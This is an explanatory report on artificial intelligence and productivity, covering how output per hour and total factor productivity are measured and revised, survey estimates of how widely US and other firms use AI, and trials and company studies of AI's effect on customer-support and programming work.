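# AI and productivity: how fast AI spreads through firms, whether computing power and electricity limit it, and whether the gains show in official statistics

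## What is productivity, and how is it measured?

Productivity is the amount of output that a firm, an industry or a whole economy gets from its inputs. Economists most often track labour productivity, which is real output divided by hours worked, because living standards can keep rising only if each hour of work produces more. Artificial intelligence (AI) ought to raise labour productivity. As of late 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

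The national figures have moved far less. US output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the rise at 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That equals the average annual rate since 1947, according to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The gap between what AI can do and what the figures record may be due partly to the economy itself and partly to how productivity is measured.

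### Output, value added and prices

Value added is a firm's or industry's output minus the goods and services it bought from others to produce it. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and buys $40 of flour, power and other supplies has a value added of $60. Statisticians prefer value added to sales for national totals because adding up sales would count the flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again when the bakery sells the bread. The value added of all industries adds up to gross domestic product (GDP).

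When a law firm pays a monthly fee for an online AI service, statisticians subtract the fee from the law firm's value added and count it in the seller's output. The law firm's value added rises only if the extra revenue and the savings on other purchases that the tool brings add up to more than the fee.

Statisticians also have to convert output in dollars into output in quantities, which they do by dividing by a deflator, a price index for the product. If law firms bill 5% more than last year and the price index for legal services has risen 2%, their real output has grown by about 3%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the index. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) points out that a new smartphone is more capable as well as more expensive. A statistician who misses the improvement will overstate inflation and understate real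 output.

The headline US productivity figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. It excludes government, non-profit institutions and households because, according to *Productivity Measures*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, statisticians estimate the output of these sectors mainly from what their workers earn. Output measured this way moves with labour input almost by definition, so it can show little or no productivity growth. An AI tool that halves the paperwork in a tax office or a state school therefore has no direct effect on the headline figure.

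The bureau measures output somewhat differently for individual industries, counting the value of everything an industry delivers to buyers outside it, including the value of purchased inputs. An industry's figure is therefore not simply part of the national figure.

### Growth accounting

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, because the workforce has become more skilled, or because firms make better use of what they already have. Growth accounting, a method that the economist Robert Solow set out in 1957, puts a number on each. It starts from a production function:

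Y = A × f(K, L)

Here Y is real value added, K the services of capital (machines, buildings, software), L the labour input, and A the level of technology. In growth rates this becomes:

growth of Y = (capital's share × growth of K) + (labour's share × growth of L) + growth of A

The shares are capital's and labour's portions of total cost, and they add up to 1. The bureau uses them to estimate how much output would rise with 1% more capital or labour, which nobody can observe directly. These estimates are exact only if markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, and the bureau assumes both.

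Labour input is more than a count of hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the current version of the handbook, describes how the agency sorts workers into 192 groups by age, education, sex and whether they are employees or self-employed. It weights each group's hours by its share of the wage bill, so that an hour from a highly paid group counts for more. Growth in labour input beyond the growth in plain hours is the change in labour composition. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the equation then gives the growth-accounting identity:

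labour productivity growth = (capital's share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth of labour composition) + TFP growth

Capital deepening is a rise in capital per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the A in the production function. TFP growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of growth in measured labour and capital.

Suppose output grows 3.0% in a year and hours grow 0.5%. Labour productivity then grows about 2.5%. If capital per hour grows 3% and capital's share of cost is 0.4, capital deepening accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points of that growth. If a slightly better educated workforce adds another 0.2 points, the remaining 2.5 − 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

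Labour productivity in US private nonfarm business rose 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, labour composition 0.4 and TFP 0.8, which sum to 2.1 because of rounding.

None of the terms measures AI separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Productivity and Super Intelligence* (its term for AI) that it captures AI use only implicitly, through the software that firms hold as capital. Servers and chips also count as capital, so heavy spending on them can raise output per hour through capital deepening alone. Sytsma warns that such a surge of investment, without any underlying gain in efficiency, could give a misleading signal about the longer run. A firm that reorganises its work around AI and gets more output from the same staff and machines raises TFP.

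When AI makes inexperienced workers better at their jobs, the gain will probably appear in TFP, at least at first. Sytsma suggests that it could appear as higher labour quality, but the bureau groups workers by age, education and sex, so a novice who starts using an AI assistant stays in the same group. The labour-composition term changes only if the mix of hours between groups changes.

### Why TFP is a residual

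Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output. Errors in measuring output, capital or labour therefore affect TFP too. In the example above, if the deflator overstated inflation by half a point, output really grew 3.5% and TFP 1.6%, so TFP growth was understated by the full half point. If capital per hour really grew 4% instead of 3%, capital deepening would account for 1.6 points and TFP for only 0.7, because 40% of an error in capital growth passes to TFP.

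Capital is hard to measure because statisticians have to combine assets as different as servers and office buildings. The bureau weights each asset by an estimated rental price, which is roughly the asset's price times the sum of the required rate of return and the rate at which it loses value. With a required return of 6%, a computer that loses 30% of its value a year has to earn 36 cents a year per dollar invested, and a building that loses 3% has to earn 9 cents. A dollar of computers therefore adds about four times as much to measured capital input as a dollar of buildings. These weights matter a good deal when firms are buying short-lived AI hardware, and they depend on assumptions about how long the hardware lasts.

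Recorded TFP also depends on how hard firms work their staff and machines. The bureau assumes that capital input grows roughly in line with the stock of capital, so a machine that stands idle half the day counts as much as one that runs round the clock. Its hours worked include coffee breaks and time spent waiting for a broken machine to be fixed. When orders fall, many firms keep their people and equipment but use them less. Recorded TFP then drops, even though the firms' know-how hasn't changed, and jumps when orders come back.

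Annual TFP growth therefore swings widely. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, TFP grew 3.9% in 2021, fell 1.1% in 2022 and grew 1.6% in 2023. Technology does not change that erratically. The pandemic also distorted the labour-composition term, which is normally among the steadier ones. It rose 2.8% in 2020, when businesses shed many of their less skilled workers, and fell 0.8% in 2021 as the economy reopened. Without that term, the mass lay-offs of low-paid staff would have appeared as a gain in efficiency.

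A single year of fast or slow TFP growth is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect from AI. Even over longer periods, TFP growth includes the effects of economies of scale, better management and the movement of workers and capital from weaker firms to stronger ones, as well as new technology.

### Who publishes the figures, and why they change

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes labour productivity figures every quarter. It takes output data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles GDP, and hours mainly from a monthly survey of employers. That survey records hours paid, so the BLS uses two other surveys to remove paid leave and add off-the-clock work. The Office for National Statistics produces comparable figures for the United Kingdom, and Eurostat collects them for the European Union.

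TFP figures take longer to produce because they require an estimate of the capital stock. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its 2025 figure on 19 March 2026, but that figure is preliminary. It uses six broad classes of asset, while the estimates for earlier years use 90 types. Because all business equipment is in one class, a shift in spending from lorries to servers does not show up in the figure until the detailed data arrive. Figures for detailed industries take even longer. In the bureau's *News Releases*, 2023 TFP for detailed manufacturing industries is dated June 2026.

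News reports tend to lead with annualised quarterly productivity growth, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. An annualised rate of 4.9% means that productivity grew about 1.2% in the quarter. Annualising magnifies any error roughly fourfold, so the change from the same quarter a year earlier is a steadier measure.

On 5 November, for example, the bureau reported annualised productivity growth of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026. On 8 December it raised that to 4.9%, Reuters reported, because the estimate of GDP growth had risen from 3.4% to 4.3%. Its estimate of productivity growth over the year rose by much less, from 2.1% to 2.4%. Revisions can also cancel out. In June the bureau cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3% because of weaker output data, Quartz (2026) reported. In August it put the estimate back to 0.8%.

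Early productivity estimates change because they rest partly on projections. The first comes out within 40 days of the end of a quarter, before much of the output data exists. The second follows 30 days later, and the third 60 days after that. Statisticians keep revising the estimates for years as they receive fuller data, update their seasonal adjustments and align the employment survey with a near-complete count of jobs. In *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024) compared the first estimate for each quarter from 2000 to 2015 with the estimate five years later. Annualised growth had moved up or down by an average of 1.6 percentage points, mostly because of revisions to output and much less because of revisions to hours. That is large compared with long-run growth of 2.1% a year, so one quarter's headline figure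 provides very little evidence about AI.

Glaser and colleagues found that early revisions replace guesses with real data, while revisions made years later come mainly from new methods, sources and definitions. In 1999, for example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count as output the software that firms write for their own use, which raised the measured level of GDP significantly but changed growth rates little. Both kinds of revision also affect TFP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) first put private business TFP growth in 2024 at 1.3%; a year later, its figure was 1.6%.

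### From a capable model to a recorded gain

Most inventions affect too little of the economy to change national productivity noticeably. Economists expect larger effects from general purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computing, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. AI may be one, because so much work consists of handling language, code and data. Sytsma notes that building the infrastructure for such a technology can raise labour productivity fairly soon through capital deepening, while TFP growth typically takes longer to appear.

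Five things must happen before a gain from AI shows up in the statistics: a model becomes able to do a task, firms adopt it, the task takes less time, each firm produces more, and statisticians record the extra real output. At a company that makes accounting software, for example, a model must first be able to write the code the company needs at an acceptable quality. The company must then adopt it, which takes money, permission, staff who know how to use it, and a supplier with enough chips and electricity to run the model. A programmer may then finish in an hour what used to take a day.

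The firm's output per hour may not have changed at that point. The new code may wait two weeks for review, or the programmer may fill the saved time with work that no customer pays for. Output per hour rises only if the firm sells more with the same hours of work, or sells the same amount with fewer.

Even then, the gain may not appear in official statistics. If the company uses AI to double the number of features and keeps the price the same, its sales in dollars may not change. Real output will then rise only if statisticians count the improvement as a fall in price when they calculate the deflator for software.

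## How many firms use AI, and how much do they use it?

An adoption rate is the share of firms or workers who report any use of AI in a stated period. Published rates for the United States at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau conducts every two weeks among businesses with employees. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly panel of senior executives. The Real-Time Population Survey gives a rate between the two. In that survey, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request.

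*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, compared the three. A month later the Census Bureau published an AI supplement to the BTOS, with extra questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues 2026) uses the supplement to calculate adoption by employment as well as by firm.

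| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Period | Weighting | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, December 2025 | One respondent per business | AI in any business function | Last two weeks | Every firm equal | 18% |
| BTOS supplement, winter 2025–26 | One respondent per business | AI in any business function | Last two weeks | By employment | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers | Generative AI for the job | None stated | Every worker equal | 41% |
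| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | Any of seven AI technologies | Current use | Every firm in the sample equal | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | Any of seven AI technologies | Current use | By employment | 78% |

### Why the rates differ

Weighting explains part of the gap. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so weighting each firm by its employment raises the rate. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but provide 56% of jobs, while firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% of firms and provide 27% of jobs. A weighted rate of 32% means that 32% of employees work for a business that uses AI, though many of them may never use it themselves.

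The supplement suggests that firm size explains less of the gap between the two business surveys than the considerable share Allen attributes to it. Weighting both surveys by employment narrows the gap from 60 points (18% against 78%) to 46. The executives' unweighted rate of 69% is no more comparable with the Census Bureau's 18%, because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up only 38% of the Atlanta Fed's sample.

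The definition of AI matters more. The Atlanta Fed shows executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them. Counting only large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, lowers the weighted rate from 78% to 54%. The Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question with a few examples in brackets. A manager whose accounting software uses machine learning to flag odd invoices might tick a box on the Atlanta Fed's list but answer no to the Census Bureau. The bureau also designed its original question to capture only significant use, and Allen suspects that some respondents still read it that way.

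Senior executives may know more about their firm's technology than whoever fills in the Census Bureau's survey, the BTOS. About a tenth of BTOS respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025. But executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

Managers may also overlook some of their staff's AI use. In the supplement, 23% of firms reported that their workers use AI for work tasks, compared with the 18% that reported using it in a business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The 23% account for 41% of employment, the same as the share of workers who report using generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey. Not everyone at these firms uses AI, so their share of employment should be well above the share of workers who use it. The two surveys cover somewhat different populations, but businesses answering the Census Bureau probably miss or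 discount some of their employees' use.

The period a survey asks about also makes a large difference. The 41% of workers who answered yes were asked a question with no time limit. Some 35% had used generative AI at work at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. Gallup found a similar pattern among 23,717 employed adults in early 2026. Half used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026).

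Other worker surveys widen the range. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported in August 2026 that a Census Bureau household survey put the share of workers who use AI on the job at about 55%. In October 2025, the Pew Research Center put it at roughly one in five, as cited by the research group Epoch AI. Estimates of daily use, at 12% and 13%, are much closer together than estimates of any use. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month could reasonably say yes or no when asked about "using AI", but a daily user will nearly always say yes.

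### The Census Bureau's survey over time

The BTOS is the most frequent of the three surveys. The bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and questions one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the form once every 12 weeks for a year. About 20,000 businesses answered each round in late 2025. The survey's weak point is its low response rate, which Bonney and colleagues put at around 10% for the supplement. If firms that use AI are more or less likely than others to respond, the estimates are off by an unknown amount.

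In September 2023, when the bureau first asked about AI, 3.7% of businesses had used it in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% had (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The question covered only AI use "in producing goods or services" until 17 November 2025, when the bureau widened it to use "in any of its business functions" and the rate jumped to about 17%.

The change had the largest proportional effect in manufacturing, where Allen found that reported use rose by 7.5 percentage points, from about 5% to 12%. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, it rose by 10.6 points from a much higher base. A factory that uses a chatbot to draft job adverts, but not on the production line, would have answered no before the change and yes after it, so comparing answers from before and after does not show how fast AI use grew.

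From December 2025 to May 2026 the rate stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. It then rose faster, reaching 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to figures a consultancy compiled for Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. With the survey question's wording unchanged, adoption had grown by about two-fifths in eleven months.

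The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new question, which covers use of "Super Intelligence or SI" and gives the old name in brackets. The rate barely moved, at 24.2% in the first round with the new wording and 25.0% in the second, which covers the two weeks to 1 November. That is the latest round in Kent Applied's compilation. The share of businesses unsure whether they use AI has risen to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026), but nobody has established that the new name is the cause.

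Short-term movements in the survey can mislead. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo Global Management published a chart showing that AI use among firms with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison found that, on the broader wording, the rate for these firms then rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October.

Firms' forecasts of their AI use have become more accurate. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over 25% in six months, but it grew by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did, according to TechInformed's report on a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper.

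AI adoption rises with firm size, except among the very smallest firms. Averaged over six rounds to early October 2026, it was 40.7% at firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% at those with 100 to 249, 21.1% at those with five to nine and 23.3% at those with one to four.

Industry matters at least as much. In May 2026 the rate was 39.7% in information, the sector that includes software and publishing, and 33.9% in finance and insurance, compared with about 14% in retail. In hotels and restaurants it was 8% at the end of 2025. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was already 50% to 60% in the supplement.

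### What executives in four countries report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The American answers come from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, and the others from similar panels run by the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University. The American and British panels don't pay participants, and staff confirm each recruit's position by telephone. These precautions matter because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of groups such as executives.

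Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. Generating text with LLMs was the most common use, at 41% of firms. Younger, larger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours.

More than 90% of respondents reported no effect of AI on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. The Census Bureau's employment results, from a much larger sample, were nearly the same. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of answers in the supplement were "no change" over six months, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

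The executives' answers about productivity refer to sales per employee. This is a cruder measure than the output per hour used in official statistics, because it also rises when prices go up or employees work longer hours. Executives may also miss small effects, since a gain of 1% over three years is hard to distinguish from other changes in a firm's sales.

The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These predictions are consistent, since output growth is roughly productivity growth plus employment growth. The productivity gain averages a little under half a percentage point a year.

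The predicted job cuts amount to about 1.75 million positions in the four countries by 2028. US employees, surveyed separately, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Neither forecast includes jobs at firms that do not exist yet, and the executives' forecast does not cover how cheaper products or higher incomes might affect hiring across the economy.

### Europe and the United States

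National surveys are a poor way to compare AI use in Europe and the US. The UK's Office for National Statistics found 9% of British firms using AI in 2023, when the BTOS rate was about 4%, but the US Census Bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. British surveys also produce different results. One found that a quarter of firms had made specific investments in AI by 2024, and the Institute of Directors found 49% using it in 2025.

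*Firm Data on AI* is more useful for comparing countries because firms in each one answered the same questions. The US had the highest adoption rate, at 78%, and Australia the lowest, at 59%, with Britain and Germany in between, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. If the 69% average across the four countries weights them equally, the British and German rates average about 70%, eight or nine points below the US rate.

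American executives are also more optimistic, expecting AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years, compared with the four-country average of 1.4%. That difference is proportionally much larger than the difference in adoption. But two large economies cannot represent all of Europe, and a yes-or-no question about use would not show a gap in how heavily firms rely on AI.

### How much adopters use AI

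Intensity of use is how much adopters use AI, measured in hours, tasks or spending. Most American adopters use it narrowly. In the supplement, 57% used AI in three or fewer of 15 business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common.

Workers also use AI for a narrow range of tasks. Among firms that reported staff using generative AI, 85% said staff used it to write or edit, 50% to search for information or technical help, and 47% to analyse documents. About two-thirds reported three or fewer kinds of task. About 66% of firms use AI only to help people with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Among firms that have replaced tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number.

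Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,106 employed adults about ten kinds of work. AI use was lowest for record-keeping, but even there a quarter of the people who do that work use AI. A fifth of all respondents reported that AI now handles at least one task they previously passed to a colleague or contractor. An adoption survey would count these people the same as someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to fix an email.

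### Usage records and company spending

Records of actual use do not depend on people's memory or on how they interpret a question. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that organisations buy and manage centrally. All the researchers were OpenAI staff or paid contractors. They measured use in output tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's answers.

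Total token use grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among organisations that had signed up by June 2025, so roughly half of the increase came from existing customers. An adoption survey would have missed that half, because it would have counted those organisations as users the whole time. Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, while the BTOS rate rose from about 18% to 19%. Tokens are an imperfect measure, since longer answers raise the count even if nobody gets more work done.

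Larger companies are more likely to buy the product. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter had 424. But among adopters, larger companies use it less per employee. This is a reason for caution about employment-weighted adoption rates, which count a company's entire workforce even if only a fraction of its staff use the product.

Use is uneven within firms too. Six months after adoption, early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. Analysts and marketing staff were also heavy users. More than half of weekly users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half for technical digital work. Many people used it for legal, financial and research tasks, but those tasks accounted for relatively few messages.

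These records cover only one supplier's product, and Chatterji and colleagues could not see how many employees in each role never use it. Message counts also don't measure how much people get done with AI, since a trainee who sends thirty short questions may accomplish less with it than an executive who sends two long ones.

Spending data cover more suppliers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, estimates adoption from what businesses pay AI companies. More than half of the businesses in its index paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That is about twice the BTOS rate for the same month, but Ramp's customers may not be representative of American businesses. The index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and it counts a company with one subscription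 the same as one that spends millions.

The two sources rank some industries differently. Retail is ahead of health care in Ramp's index. In the BTOS, however, about 22% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in April 2026, well above the rate in retail. One possible reason is that clinics get AI through their medical-records software, so their use would not appear as a payment to an AI company.

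### From adoption to hours worked

Output per hour depends on how much work people do with AI, and that share can be far smaller than the adoption rate. Suppose an economy has 100 firms with ten employees each, and everyone works 40 hours a week, for a total of 40,000 hours. Twenty firms use AI, so the adoption rate is 20%. In those firms half the staff use it, which is 100 people, and each spends eight hours a week working with it. That makes 800 hours, or 2% of the total:

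0.20 (share of firms) × 0.50 (share of their staff) × 0.20 (share of those people's hours) = 0.02

Eight hours a week is a generous assumption. Executives in *Firm Data on AI* average 1.5 hours, which would lower the estimate from 2% to about 0.4%. The estimate would be higher if adopters are larger than other firms. If they employ 32% of employees, as in the Census Bureau's supplement, the original 2% becomes 3.2%.

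The worker survey can lead to a similar result, despite a much higher adoption rate. In November 2025, 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, and another 23% had used it at least once but not daily. If the daily users spent an hour with it each workday and the others an hour a week, the average across all workers would be 0.12 × 5 + 0.23 × 1 = 0.83 hours a week. That is about 2% of a 40-hour week, even though 41% of workers count as users. On these assumptions, daily users account for more than 70% of the time spent with AI. Doubling the number of less frequent users would add about half a percentage point to the share of hours, while doubling the time daily users spend with AI would add 1.5 points without changing the adoption rate.

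## How much more do workers and firms produce with AI?

Estimates of the productivity gain from AI are smaller for whole firms than for single tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most studies of single tasks find gains of 15% to 50%. Estimates for whole firms are usually a few per cent or less. In Denmark, pay and hours in occupations exposed to AI had barely changed two years after ChatGPT appeared. Some of the gap is real, because faster work at one stage of a job doesn't always lead to more finished products. Differences in the studies' methods and in the age of the AI tools also explain some of it.

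### Trials of single tasks

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company gave agents a chat assistant at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and the least experienced resolved 30% to 35% more, according to Imas's running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their work sometimes slipped. The job suited the tool unusually well because the work is done in text and many of the answers can be found in past conversations.

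Much of the other evidence comes from programmers, because software companies log every change to their code. In three trials in 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave randomly chosen developers GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested the next few lines of code. Nearly 5,000 developers took part. Those using the tool completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. But the success rate of their builds, or attempts to turn code into a working program, fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests more trial and error.

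METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR 2026). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

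The two results are compatible. The company trials covered thousands of developers, and the less experienced ones gained the most. METR tested a few expert developers working on code they already understood, where an assistant has less to offer and checking its suggestions takes time.

Results for other office work also depend on the task. In a 2023 experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4. When tasks were within the model's abilities, consultants who had it completed 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work that evaluators rated 40% higher. On a task outside its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than colleagues without AI, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers.

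One of the largest trials tested AI image recognition by randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening. With AI, radiologists made 44% fewer readings (61,248 compared with 109,692) and found more cancers (338 compared with 262). Few workplace studies measure both the labour saved and the quality of the result this well.

The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, some with an assistant running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and others without one. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.14 with it. Most of the gap returned in a follow-up exercise without AI.

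Outside experiments, experienced people sometimes gain more from AI than beginners do. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that the whole gain came from experienced users, even though beginners used AI for more of their code. One possible reason is that experimenters give everyone the same suitable task, while at work people must decide what to give the AI and judge whether its answer is right.

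### Evidence on newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took less time with AI on average, but the confidence intervals for both groups of developers include no effect. The estimated saving was 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

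METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

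Finishing a task faster can also cause problems later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some students used an agent that edited the code directly, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well. When everyone then had to extend their own program without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, because they started with better code.

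For the tools of 2026, the best evidence comes from company records without random assignment. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that carry out programming work from typed instructions. It uses the output of engineers who never used either tool to estimate what those who used one in the week of 5 January 2026 would have produced without it. Through late April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). Microsoft's engineers had been using older AI tools for years, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those tools.

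Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no effect when they applied the same method to a false start date in October 2025, which makes it less likely that the trends already differed. This test can't rule out that the keenest engineers happened to have more to ship that winter. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

### From more code to more software

Most research on programmers measures intermediate steps, going no further than the pull request (a proposed code change). Of the 14 studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine measured the time taken to finish a task, four counted commits (saved batches of changes) and one counted lines of code. None of these measures shows whether customers received more or better software.

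He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools, mainly Claude Code. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

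It is less certain how much of the doubling in output came from AI. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they started using AI, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated its effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026 and could reflect better models, automated code review or causes unrelated to AI.

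Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further among those who used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. But busy developers naturally use the tools more, which weakens this pattern as evidence that AI raised output. To address this problem, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, used data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks and compared weeks in which the same engineer spent similar time coding. According to He and colleagues, engineers completed roughly 40%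 more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the setting was close to ideal, with generous budgets and a lot of new code. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022. The estimate for older projects was 12% and not statistically significant, which is at least consistent with the slowdown METR found in mature projects.

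The extra code also had costs that the pull-request count doesn't measure. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold. This spending is subtracted when calculating the company's value added.

Reviewing became a bottleneck. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company turned to automated review, which eventually covered 84% of pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers reversed changes stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that rate wouldn't reveal code that works today and will be hard to maintain later.

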